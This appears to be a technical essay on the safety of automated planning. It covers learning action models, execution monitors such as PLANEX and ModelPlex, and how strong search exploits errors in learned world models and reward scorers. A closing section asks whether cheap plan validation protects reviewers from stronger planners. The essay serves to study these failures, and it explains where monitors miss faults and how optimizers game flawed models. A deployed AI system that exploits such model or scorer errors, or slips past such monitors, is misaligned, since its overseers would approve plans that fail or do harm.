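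For example, a robot might watch three successful trips to learn the action "drive" in a vaccine model that includes "gate unlocked". After comparing the first two trips, the program drops two requirements because the driver left the crate behind on the second. On the third trip, the crate in the store was already warm.

| Trip | Requirements for "drive" that remain |
|---|---|
| With the cold crate | robot at store, robot not at clinic, holding, crate not at store, crate not at clinic, crate cold, gate unlocked |
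| Without the crate | robot at store, robot not at clinic, crate not at clinic, crate cold, gate unlocked |
| Without the crate, which is warm | robot at store, robot not at clinic, crate not at clinic, gate unlocked |

The gate was open each time, so the program has no evidence to rule out "gate unlocked" and keeps it on the list, even though nobody told it that gates matter.

The program learns an action's effects by comparing the state before the action with the state after it and recording each change. If a cooling unit lost power on the first trip, the program would record deleting "crate cold" as an effect of "drive".

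If each action's real preconditions and effects depend only on the listed facts, and the program sees those facts correctly, any plan that is valid in the learned model works in the world. The argument goes one action at a time:

1. A real precondition was true every time the action succeeded, so the program never dropped it. If all the learned preconditions hold, the real ones do too, and the action works.
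2. Every effect that the program recorded is real, because the program saw the action cause it.
3. Suppose the action has a real effect that the program never recorded. Then the fact already had its new value every time, so the program still lists that value as a precondition. Whenever the learned model allows the action, this effect changes nothing.

The learned model therefore predicts the real state, and the same reasoning applies to the next action. This guarantee holds after a single observation, but it rules out only false acceptances, so plans that would work may still be rejected. After one trip, for example, the robot cannot drive without a crate under the learned model, even though it could in reality.

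More observations make the model more useful without making it less safe. Suppose the program sees *m* successful plans for tasks drawn at random from some fixed source. With *A* actions and *F* facts, the program can learn at most $3^{2AF}$ different models, because each fact can be required to be true, required to be false or not required by each action, and can be made true, made false or left alone. If a particular model rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the source's plans, the chance that it accepts all *m* training plans is below $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The learned model always accepts its training plans, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it will reject no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new ones, as long as

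$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(2AF\ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For three actions and seven facts, 983 deliveries are enough to be 95% sure that the model accepts at least 95% of future ones. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer would often be enough. Each extra fact adds about 132 deliveries, so a modeller who isn't sure whether gates matter can include them with a modest increase in data. In a conformant check, by contrast, each unknown fact doubles the number of cases.

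Only this second guarantee requires the new tasks to resemble the training tasks. If the robot moves to a different store where everything works the same way, the model may reject nearly every plan, but the plans it accepts will still succeed.

The safety guarantee does depend on the other conditions, and later papers relax several of them:

- *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) learns descriptions with variables, so that what the program sees one truck do also counts for other trucks.
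- *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) allows effects that happen by chance.
- *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) deals with quantities such as fuel.
- *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) drops the requirement that the program sees every fact.
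- *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch and colleagues, 2024) allows an action's effects to depend on the situation.

The assumption that the vocabulary is complete is harder to relax. Sharma and colleagues observe that the methods they reviewed for learning action models all assume complete knowledge of which facts describe the world. If "gate unlocked" isn't among those facts, the program can't keep it as a precondition. From any number of weekday deliveries, it would learn a model without the gate and accept the Sunday plan. The argument above fails at its first step, because one of the real preconditions was never on the list.

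### Models written by language models

Language models can write an action model from a description in ordinary English, and they were trained on a great deal of text about things like roads and gates, so they are a promising source of missing vocabulary. Bercher and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues in which a language model is given a description of a failed plan, suggests why it failed and changes the action model to match. The method repairs only preconditions, but unlike the programs that search for the fewest edits, it can introduce new objects and new kinds of fact. For example, a language model given a report that a robot stopped on its way out of the store might well suggest a gate as the cause.

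Language models might help with choosing between repairs to an action model. Bercher and colleagues mention work by Caglar and colleagues (2024) that uses them to estimate how likely an edit is to make sense. If the evidence from a failed delivery fits both "drive requires the gate to be unlocked" and "drive requires the crate to be warm" equally well, a language model should rate the first as more plausible. Even the more plausible repair may leave something out, such as a fallen tree blocking the road.

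A model that looks right can easily be wrong. *Planetarium* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested the related task of translating English descriptions into an initial state and a goal. About 96% of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote could be parsed, and about 94% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only about a quarter matched the English description. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer language models may do better, but the result shows that a planner finding a solution is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

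Researchers often try to improve generated models by sending error messages back to the language model. The messages may come from a validator such as VAL or from an environment in which a program tries out actions. If a validator rejects a plan that ought to work, the rejection shows that the action model is too strict, as it would for any plan known to work. But a validator can't detect that "drive" lacks a precondition, because it accepts the plan under that model. An environment can reveal the missing precondition if its version of the road has a gate.

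The scores should also be interpreted with care. Researchers commonly score a generated model by comparing it with a reference model that a person wrote. If the reference leaves out the gate, a generated model that includes the gate loses marks, while one that also omits it gets full marks. Many studies also use a small number of well-known planning domains, whose reference models may have been in the language model's training data.

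A more direct test for the vaccine robot would be to carry out, on both ordinary days and Sundays, a hundred plans that are valid in the generated model and count how many cold crates reach the clinic.

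## Detecting model errors during execution

A robot can compare the world with its model while it carries out a plan, and change what it does next if the two don't match. This is called *execution monitoring*, and it is nearly as old as STRIPS. Counting cold crates after a hundred deliveries would show how often the vaccine model leads to failure, but too late to save any of those crates.

The group that built STRIPS also wrote PLANEX, which carried out STRIPS plans on a real robot. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain how PLANEX kept track of what the rest of a plan needed. They stored each plan in a *triangle table*, which has a row for each action and one for the goal. Each row lists the facts the action or goal needs, and the columns show where those facts come from.

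| Needed by | True from the start | Added by "load" | Added by "drive" | Added by "unload" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | robot at store, crate at store | | | |
| Drive | robot at store | | | |
| Unload | | holding | robot at clinic | |
| Goal | crate cold | | | crate at clinic |

Suppose the robot is about to drive. The remaining actions will make "robot at clinic" and "crate at clinic" true, so only the other facts in the bottom three rows must already hold. Fikes and colleagues call this set of required facts a *kernel*, and the vaccine plan has four kernels.

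| Next action | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Load | robot at store, crate at store, crate cold |
| Drive | robot at store, holding, crate cold |
| Unload | robot at clinic, holding, crate cold |
| None, because the goal holds | crate at clinic, crate cold |

After every action, PLANEX searches this list from the bottom up for the first kernel whose facts all hold, then executes the action on that line. This lets it skip steps that are no longer needed because of a lucky outcome and repeat steps that didn't work. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

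Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, states that if a kernel's facts are true in the world and the remaining actions have the effects in their descriptions, the rest of the plan will achieve the goal. This is the validator's guarantee, applied from the present moment onward. The robot no longer relies on the descriptions of actions it has finished, as long as it has looked at their results.

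### What the table catches

When the vaccine robot reaches the locked gate, its position shows that it hasn't reached the clinic. PLANEX can therefore detect that "drive" failed, although the model has no fact about gates. Unlike any check made before execution, this doesn't require anyone to anticipate the obstacle, as long as the obstacle stops the robot from doing something measurable.

Recovering is harder. If the gate counts as part of the store, "robot at store" is still true, so PLANEX finds the kernel for "drive" and has the robot try the gate again. Fikes's algorithm doesn't limit how many times this can repeat. If the gate counts as neither the store nor the clinic, no kernel holds, and STRIPS can't find a new plan because every action requires the robot to be at the store or the clinic.

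The robot can recover more easily when its model already has a fact for the obstacle. Fikes describes an imagined run in which the robot believes that a door is open, drives up to it and finds it closed. Once the robot corrects that fact, no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a new route through two other doors. Fikes and colleagues report a similar run on the real robot, which found a box blocking a door and went round through another room. PLANEX could reroute the robot without a new plan because the stored plan used variables for the rooms and doors.

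PLANEX can miss the problem with the cooling unit. "Crate cold" is in all four kernels, so a thermometer reading after the drive would make every kernel false by showing that the crate is warm. But PLANEX tests kernels against the robot's stored description of the world. If nobody measures the temperature, that description still contains "crate cold", because "drive" doesn't delete it. The robot unloads the crate, the last kernel appears to hold, and PLANEX reports success.

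The table suggests that a thermometer for the crate would be useful. "Crate cold" is true at the start and the goal requires it, so all three actions must leave it true. A fact that must stay true through many actions without a sensor checking it deserves a reviewer's attention.

Fikes and colleagues also considered what to do if an action repeatedly fails to produce one of its listed effects. Someone could remove the effect from the description, add a precondition, or fix the routine that moves the robot. They had no algorithm for any of these changes, although offline repair programs can now make the first two. They remarked that the problem arises only with real robots, since a simulated action does whatever its programmers wrote.

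### Deviations that don't affect the plan

A monitor can react to any difference between the predicted state and the observed one, or only to differences that threaten the rest of the plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines both approaches for hierarchical plans. The program REWRITE replans after any unexpected change. SHOPFixer uses *causal links*, which record that a later step depends on a fact, much as the entries in a triangle table do. It keeps the old plan if the change breaks none of the remaining preconditions. IPyHOPPER simulates the rest of the plan from the new state.

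In tests on three standard sets of planning problems, without physical robots, REWRITE was often the slowest because it recomputed so much of the plan. Causal links helped on larger problems, and simple simulation could be faster on smaller ones.

Ignoring harmless changes saves work, but the monitor relies on the model to decide which changes are harmless. Suppose the crate has a power light that goes out when the robot leaves the store. The bare model doesn't connect power with temperature, so no remaining step depends on the light. A monitor that uses causal links would therefore ignore the only early warning. A robot can preserve this evidence by recording every deviation for someone to read later while it continues with the plan.

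### Monitors derived from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, deal with computers that control continuous physical processes. In their main example, a controller keeps a water tank from overflowing. Let *x* be the amount of water in the tank, *m* the most it can hold, and *f* the rate at which water flows in, with negative values for draining. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds and may choose any flow with

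$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

In the model, the amount of water changes at exactly the chosen rate, and a theorem prover can show that the tank never overflows. But real valves can fail, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that such a proof applies to the real system only as far as the model is adequate.

ModelPlex turns the model into tests that run alongside the real system, with a computer-checked proof that the tests are right. It produces three kinds of monitor:

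- A *controller monitor* compares the chosen flow with the flows that the model allows.
- A *model monitor* compares two successive measurements and tests whether the model could have led from one to the other.
- A *prediction monitor* tests whether the chosen flow would still be safe until the next check if the real flow differed from the chosen one by up to a stated margin.

Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 8 litres and the controller runs every 4 seconds. The model allows a flow of at most 0.5 litres a second. If the controller chooses 0.25, the tank should contain 9 litres after 4 seconds. If it contains 9.6 litres instead, water came in at 0.4 litres a second, so the model monitor raises an alarm even though the tank has not overflowed. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, choosing 0.5 could bring the contents to 10.4 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects any choice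 above 0.4.

As long as a ModelPlex monitor's tests succeed, the original safety proof applies to the running system. When a test fails, a fail-safe controller from the verified model takes over, but it keeps the system safe only if the real process stays within the margin and the checks are frequent enough. Without a margin, ModelPlex can still detect deviations whenever it takes a measurement, but Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort to limit the damage. Simplex, an older design, also switches from an unverified controller to a verified one, but ModelPlex tests the physical part of the model as well as the controller's choices.

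Without the monitors, an unsafe controller and a small deviation from the model would have broken the safety condition in a simulated tank. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

As with the gate, the model doesn't need to include leaking valves for the tests to detect a leak, because a leak changes the water level. But if the leak let in dirty water at the expected rate, every test would succeed and the leak would go undetected.

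### Checking language-model plans on a graph

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model both before and during execution. A language model writes a plan for a household robot, such as fetching a potato from the fridge. GAVEL works through the plan on a graph of rooms, objects and their relations, using an action model that gives the preconditions and effects of nine basic actions. If the robot tries to grasp something from too far away, GAVEL inserts the missing movement itself. It sends a problem back to the language model only if the action model doesn't determine the correction.

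They tested this on 100 tasks that needed about 12 actions each. With a small language model, Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average number of plans requested |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 41.2% | 1 |
| Errors sent back to the language model | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Automatic corrections only | 76.2% | 1 |
| GAVEL, which uses both | 91.8% | 1.5 |

GAVEL also helped stronger language models. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 38.6% of the time alone and 99.4% with GAVEL. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 24.6% and 99.2%.

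All of this took place in simulation, and the graph and the simulator shared the same action rules, so the graph could hardly lack a precondition that the simulator enforced. Wang and colleagues even formally define the problem using one function to compute both the predicted state and the real one. The near-perfect scores show how much a validator helps when its action model is right, but they provide no evidence about preconditions missing from the model, such as a gate being unlocked. The researchers acknowledge one such gap, since the graph doesn't represent whether the robot's arm can physically reach an object.

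GAVEL uses observations during execution to correct its estimates of where objects are, since the room it ranks as most likely for an unseen object is right only 47% of the time. Tracking all the possible rooms and reordering tasks as observations come in shortened the robot's travel by about 5.4%. GAVEL doesn't revise preconditions or effects, so a robot that failed at the gate would still have the same description of "drive".

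### Keeping several explanations open

A robot that revises its action model has to choose among explanations for a failure. After the failure at the gate, seven different one-line repairs fitted the evidence, and all of them were wrong. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) suggests keeping every repair that fits and using all of them to decide what to do next.

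They simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that a job must go through in order. A hidden precondition determines which combinations of four on/off settings each stage accepts. The controller starts with a wrong precondition and six observations for each stage. It can try a route through both stages, pay for a test, or use a backup that always finishes the job at a cost of 8. If the remaining repairs give the stages probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of accepting, and trying them costs $c_A$ and $c_B$, the expected cost of a route is

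$$c_A + p_A c_B + 8\,(1 - p_A p_B)$$

In one recorded decision, the backup looked cheapest. A test costing 1 had a 27.8% chance of showing that the second stage would accept a certain combination, which would reduce the expected cost of the job to 3.41. Otherwise the cost would stay at 8. The expected total with the test was

$$1 + 0.278 \times 3.41 + 0.722 \times 8 \approx 7.72$$

This is slightly below 8, so the controller bought the test. The stage accepted, and the job cost 4.25 in all.

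A language model, GPT-6 Astra, also proposed a repair for each of the 48 hidden preconditions, and 16 of its proposals were completely correct.

A mixture that gave each of these proposals half the weight, and divided the other half equally among all the repairs that fitted, cost 2.14% less than using the proposals alone. The mixture did better on 8 devices and worse on 9, so the saving came from large gains on a few devices.

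Giving all the repairs equal weight worked even better when each device did 64 jobs in a row and the controller learned from every result. Neither controller in this table ran any tests.

| Starting weights | Total cost | Jobs sent straight to the backup | Wrong proposals refuted, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on the language model's repair | 8,500.25 | 741 | 16 |
| Equal | 7,959.50 | 571 | 30 |

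The likely reason is that a controller that gives too much weight to a wrong repair avoids the actions that would refute it, though Hwang and Won caution that their counts don't prove this. The same would apply to the vaccine robot if its model were repaired to rule out driving with a crate. The robot might never try it again, and so never detect that the gate was the problem.

The method assumes that the true precondition is among the candidates, that it doesn't change, and that the backup never fails. Nobody has tested it on hardware. A failed attempt in these simulations also carries a known penalty and breaks nothing, which makes learning from failure unusually easy.

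### When monitoring doesn't help

Some harm can't be reversed by the time a sensor detects it. If a thermometer at the clinic shows that the vaccine is warm, the staff can cool the crate again, but the vaccine may already be useless. Even if the crate is lost, planners can use the failure to improve the model for the next delivery. Engineers learned in the same way from the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

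A monitor also misses harm that appears after it stops. PLANEX halts as soon as the goal holds. If the drive drains the battery of a well-insulated crate, the crate might still be cold when the robot unloads it and become warm an hour later. A thermometer reading at delivery would be correct, and the robot would report success.

A sensor can also fail together with the thing it measures. Suppose the thermometer shares the crate's power supply, and its display keeps the last reading when the power fails. The monitor then receives "cold" for the whole journey. An added sensor helps only if it doesn't depend on the assumption it is supposed to test.

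A fallback can also depend on the model's mistaken assumption. If the vaccine robot is told to stop and wait for help whenever anything goes wrong, waiting is safe only if the crate stays cold away from the store, which is what the model wrongly assumed. Ariane 5's backup navigation unit had this weakness because it ran the same software as the main one. ModelPlex's fail-safe controller would have it too if the fallback were to close a valve that had jammed open.

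### Which plans a reviewer can approve provisionally

A reviewer can approve a plan provisionally if the robot will notice a mistake in time to put it right. For an error that somebody can describe, this means that

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where all three times are measured in the same units and harm is counted from the moment the error occurs.

Suppose the vaccine spoils 20 minutes after the crate loses power, and the power fails as the robot leaves the store. If a thermometer takes 12 minutes to show a clear rise, the robot needs another 12 to drive back, so the vaccine spoils even though the thermometer worked. With a power light that goes out within a minute, the robot can be back within 2 minutes of the failure. But only someone who had thought about the power supply would monitor the light, while the goal already mentions temperature and so suggests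 using a thermometer.

The reviewer shouldn't rely on the action model to decide what can be undone. If the model has an action for driving back, a trip to the clinic and back returns every fact to its original value, including "crate cold", even though the real crate has spent the whole trip without power. Better evidence would be a record of the robot making the round trip with a crate that was still cold afterwards.

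For errors that nobody can describe, $t_{\text{harm}}$ is unknown, and the reviewer can only limit the possible harm. The store could first send a crate of water with an independent thermometer, on a day when someone can walk beside the robot. A locked gate would then only delay the trip by a few minutes, a warm crate would do no harm, and both would show what the model lacks. The staff could approve that trip based on the bare model. They shouldn't approve giving the vaccine to patients on the same basis, because a mistake then may not show for months and nobody can undo an injection.

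## Why a strong search finds the errors in a model

A validator treats a plan the same way whether a person wrote it or a planner found it, but the source affects how likely the plan is to fail. A driver writing a delivery plan mostly repeats what worked last time. A planner searches many sequences of actions for one that is valid in the model. Some of the plans it finds work, and others are valid only because of an error in the model. Since these plans are not a random sample, a model that is accurate about plans in general can still be wrong about most of them.

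### Rare plans and rare errors

Suppose there are 1,000,000 candidate plans, of which 100 would succeed in the real world. The model accepts all 100, along with one in 1,000 of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 plans. The model classifies about 99.9% of the candidates correctly, but only about 9% of the plans it accepts would succeed.

| Candidates that would succeed | Share of failing plans that the model accepts | Plans accepted | Accepted plans that succeed |
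|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,100 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 200 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,500 | 99.9% |

Cutting the false acceptance rate tenfold raises the share that succeed to about 50%. In the bottom row, half the candidates would work, as they might if experienced drivers had written them, so the original error rate hardly matters.

These percentages give the planner's chance of success only if it is equally likely to pick any of the accepted plans. In that case, looking at more candidates makes the planner more likely to find an accepted plan, but doesn't change the 9%. Real planners usually pick plans that use few resources or score highly. If this makes the planner ten times as likely to pick any given false acceptance as any given working plan, its chance of success falls from 9% to about 1%. If it makes working plans ten times as likely to be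 picked instead, the chance rises to about 50%.

A planner that prefers short plans often chooses ones that fail in the real world, because a missing precondition lets it skip a necessary step. Suppose the gate is locked and the vaccine robot can open it, but the model doesn't list "gate unlocked" as a precondition of "drive". The three-action plan and a four-action plan that opens the gate are then both valid in the model. A planner that prefers short plans will always propose the three-action plan, which fails because the gate is still locked.

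### The optimizer's curse

Ranking plans by an estimated score causes a related problem even if the estimates are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out their argument. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ an estimate that is neither too high nor too low on average. If $i^*$ is the option with the highest estimate, then

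$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*}\big] \ge 0$$

The estimate for $i^*$ is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so $i^*$ is overestimated by at least as much. The overestimate for the truly best option averages zero, so the overestimate for $i^*$ averages at least zero.

For example, suppose three routes to the clinic all take 30 minutes, and the estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The lowest of the three estimates averages about 21.5 minutes, so a robot that picks that route arrives about 8.5 minutes later than planned on average. With ten routes, the lowest estimate averages about 14.6 minutes.

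The gap shrinks if the options' true values differ, because the option chosen then tends to be the best one. However, it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives an average gap of 0.54 standard deviations, instead of 0.22, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. A planner with a prior expectation of half an hour for such routes would treat a 15-minute estimate as mostly luck. This removes the average disappointment if the prior expectations are right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities would come from.

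The curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the example, no other route would have been quicker. A systematic error in a model can do more damage, because a longer search may replace a working plan with one that fails.

### Early work on learned models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Some programs also learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recounts that by 2018 researchers were describing policies as "exploiting" the uncertain parts of such models, and that *model exploitation* soon became the usual name for this.

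*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) kept simulated runs short and started them from states the program had visited in the real task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the total reward, or *return*, in the model was highly correlated with the return in the real task, so the policy may not have exploited the model's errors at all. Runs of 200 steps were still accurate enough to learn from but produced worse policies than shorter runs, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate.

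Their method also trained an *ensemble*, a group of separate models, and chose among them at random so that the policy couldn't rely on one model's mistakes. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examined the opposite approach of following whichever model predicts the best result. This tended to pick the least accurate model, through the same selection effect that occurs when a search chooses among plans.

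### Planning inside learned world models

Many recent planners use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts, usually in compressed form, what a camera will show after a series of actions. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested such a planner on Wall, a task in which an agent has to go through a door into another room. In each round of the search, the planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, and samples new ones around them. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving.

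After 30 rounds, the planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On all 61 problems where the researchers could compare the two, the model gave the failing plan a higher score than the working one.

The researchers traced the problem to the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model predicted only half the change in position that an action causes. The model's error on its validation data looked normal. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

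In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary actions with a planner's choices more directly. They gave one fixed world model eight candidate action sequences at a time, then executed all eight from the same state in a simulated maze.

| Source of the candidates | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | How often the model picked the best of eight | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
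| Recorded behaviour | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 |
| Prolonged search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 |

The gap is the real distance from the goal minus the predicted distance, both measured in the model's internal representation. Picking at random would find the best candidate 12.5% of the time, so the model's rankings were useless for plans from its own search. Those plans may have been harder to rank because they were more alike, but that wouldn't explain why the gap was nine times as large. The plans chosen from the search still ended nearer the goal than those chosen from the recorded plans, but most of the benefit came early. In another test, ten search steps reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, and after 90 steps it was 23.4.

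Search can exploit a learned goal in the same way. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave a planner an exact simulator and a scorer trained on human comparisons of behaviour. The scorer agreed with 97% of held-out comparisons. Yet a hard search against it failed in all 20 runs to open a drawer, while the imitation policy from which the search started succeeded in all ten of its runs. The arm would pull at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Another scorer, trained on synthetic comparisons, was 88% accurate on held-out examples, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals.

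Not every planner exploits its model's errors in this way. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven finished by failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, but the other six failed at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured a gap of about 2 between predicted and received return for every planner it tried, and found no evidence that its gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports fairly small gaps on one task, and suggests that planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step kept them small.

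### How much error is safe

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, apart from trivial cases, if a model's ranking of policies doesn't exactly match their real-world ranking, any rich enough set of policies contains two that the model puts in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will choose the worse of the two, or that the difference between them is large enough to matter.

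The paper therefore also works out how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any action in any state, and $\varepsilon$ the largest reversal that the user will tolerate. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts for less, it is enough that

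$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

where the left side is roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that allows about 31 steps.

A missing precondition makes this guarantee almost worthless. At the locked gate, the bare vaccine model assigns probability 1 to "drive" reaching the clinic, but in the world it never does, so $\delta$ is 1. It stays at 1 even if the rest of the model is perfect, because $\delta$ measures the worst error, not the average. The paper's exact formula then covers only $1 + \varepsilon$ steps.

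### Remedies and what they cost

One common remedy is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 61%, well below the 82% that Tian and colleagues reached by correcting the data. In Bakshi and Bose's tests with synthetic comparisons, the drawer was opened in all ten runs with a similar penalty and in 11 of 20 without it. With human comparisons, it was opened in only one run out of ten with the penalty. The disagreement understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same comparisons share mistakes. The method also penalises good plans that are unfamiliar, much as a large worst-case uncertainty set does.

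A planner can also stay close to behaviour that somebody has tried. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on recorded behaviour to propose actions suited to the current goal, and used the world model only to choose among them. The average gap fell to 1.2, and the chosen actions ended slightly nearer the goal than those from prolonged search. Bakshi and Bose limited the search according to how well the scorer had ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. When they judged those rankings against the true returns, their planner succeeded in every run on two arm tasks. But in the tests with synthetic comparisons, its return was only 86% to 94% of what the imitation policy achieved without search, and on a window-opening task, where search helps, limiting the search reduced the return.

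Looking only a short way ahead also lowers a planner's success rate. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked the real outcome succeeded 23% of the time when it looked five steps ahead and 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead. When it could observe the result of every step and replan, those rates rose to 30% and 52%.

Developers can instead retrain the model on what the planner itself proposes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) corrects the planner's trajectories and trains the world model further on the results. Bakshi and Bose did something similar with their scorer. When half of its 500 synthetic comparisons came from the planner's own trajectories, hard search opened the drawer in eight of ten runs, up from 11 of 20. Adding the penalty for disagreement then raised the return above the imitation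 policy's. Retraining targets the errors that the search has found, but someone has to carry out the failing plans first.

### A second model

Testing the chosen plans on a model that another team built can be very effective. If that model also accepts all the working plans and one in 1,000 of the failing ones, and its errors are independent of the original model's, it will accept only about one of the failing plans among the 1,100 accepted plans from the start of this section. About 99% of the plans that pass both models will then succeed.

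Suppose both teams left out the gate, and this omission accounts for 900 of the 1,000 false acceptances. Both models accept those 900 plans, so only about 10% of the plans that pass both will succeed, barely better than the original 9%. Adding more models without a gate wouldn't help, even if there were ten. Agreement between models is evidence only against errors they don't share, and modellers who work from the same map or the same weekday deliveries will probably share many errors. The ensemble on Wall probably did too little for the same reason, if all its members learned from the same mislabelled positions.

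Bakshi and Bose's experiment shows the value of an independent judge. When the person whose comparisons had trained the scorer also ranked the 100 test pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in five of ten runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it searched very little and succeeded in all ten.

Independence takes a lot of work, because the other team has to look at the road itself instead of reading the original team's notes. They also have to keep their model out of the search, because a planner that optimises against both models can look for plans that exploit the errors in both.

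### When a stronger search does no harm

In chess, the rules define which moves are possible and what each one changes, so an action model can be exact. If a search works out a forced checkmate to the end, the checkmate is real, and searching further can only find more of them. (A program's scores for unfinished positions are still estimates, and the optimizer's curse applies to those.)

The true reward and an exact simulator also helped Bakshi and Bose's planner. With both, hard search earned 980 on a simulated running task, compared with 412 for the imitation policy. On Hopper, though, harder search reduced the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the robot often fell later than that.

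A stronger search can also improve plans even when the model is imperfect. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) widened the search while scoring plans with the same model, which raised the success rate of single plans on Push-T, a standard test task, from 12.5% to 67.4%. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics and found that the planner barely improved, because the search was not finding good plans. In *PlayWorld* (2026), some robot policies learned actions that made sense only inside a faulty world model, yet often still worked on the real robot.

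To test whether a planner searches too hard, Tian and colleagues suggest running it on about 50 problems, executing its current plan after every round of search, and counting how often a later plan fails on a problem that an earlier one solved. This is easy in a simulator, provided the simulator is accurate. Testing the vaccine robot this way would require many physical runs with crates of water.

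## Whether a cheap check should reassure a reviewer

Trial runs with crates of water take days, whereas a validator can check the vaccine plan in a fraction of a second. A busy reviewer will be tempted to rely on the quicker test. There is a respectable argument for doing so, even when the planner is much cleverer than the person who has to approve its plans:

1. Checking a plan takes far less work than finding one.
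2. A reviewer can therefore check plans that they could never have found.
3. A reviewer who checks every plan can stop the ones that would fail or do harm.
4. Review therefore protects people from a planner that is stronger than they are.

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors takes longer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares a proof of safety to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. It adds that a program for checking proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people don't have to understand the proof.

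But the argument uses "check" in two senses. The check that takes little computation establishes that a plan is valid in the model. To stop bad plans, a check would have to establish that a plan will succeed in the world without doing harm. In the locked gate example, the validator correctly finds the plan valid in the model, and the bad plan goes ahead.

We can repair the argument by adding a premise that the model is right about everything the plan depends on, but nothing makes this premise easy to check. A guard who has seen the locked gate can refute it in one sentence. To confirm it, a reviewer has to deal with the qualification problem. How much work this takes depends on the road, and a shorter plan or a faster computer does little to reduce it.

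### What the cheap check is good for

A correct validator catches faulty derivations from any source. Even a clever or persuasive planner can't get it to accept an action whose listed preconditions are false. This matters in practice because language models make many mistakes of this kind, as the GAVEL experiments with household tasks showed.

Some plans are hard to check even within the model, but a planner can supply a *certificate*, an object that makes the check easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. Suppose engineers want to know whether a controller will always bring a swinging pendulum to rest. They can't simulate every starting position, so they look for a function that gives each state a number, rather like its energy, that keeps falling until the pendulum is at rest. Finding a suitable function may take a long search or a trained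 neural network, but confirming that the number falls is much easier. The engineers calculate that fall from their equations, though, so if the equations leave out wind, the certificate applies only to a pendulum in still air.

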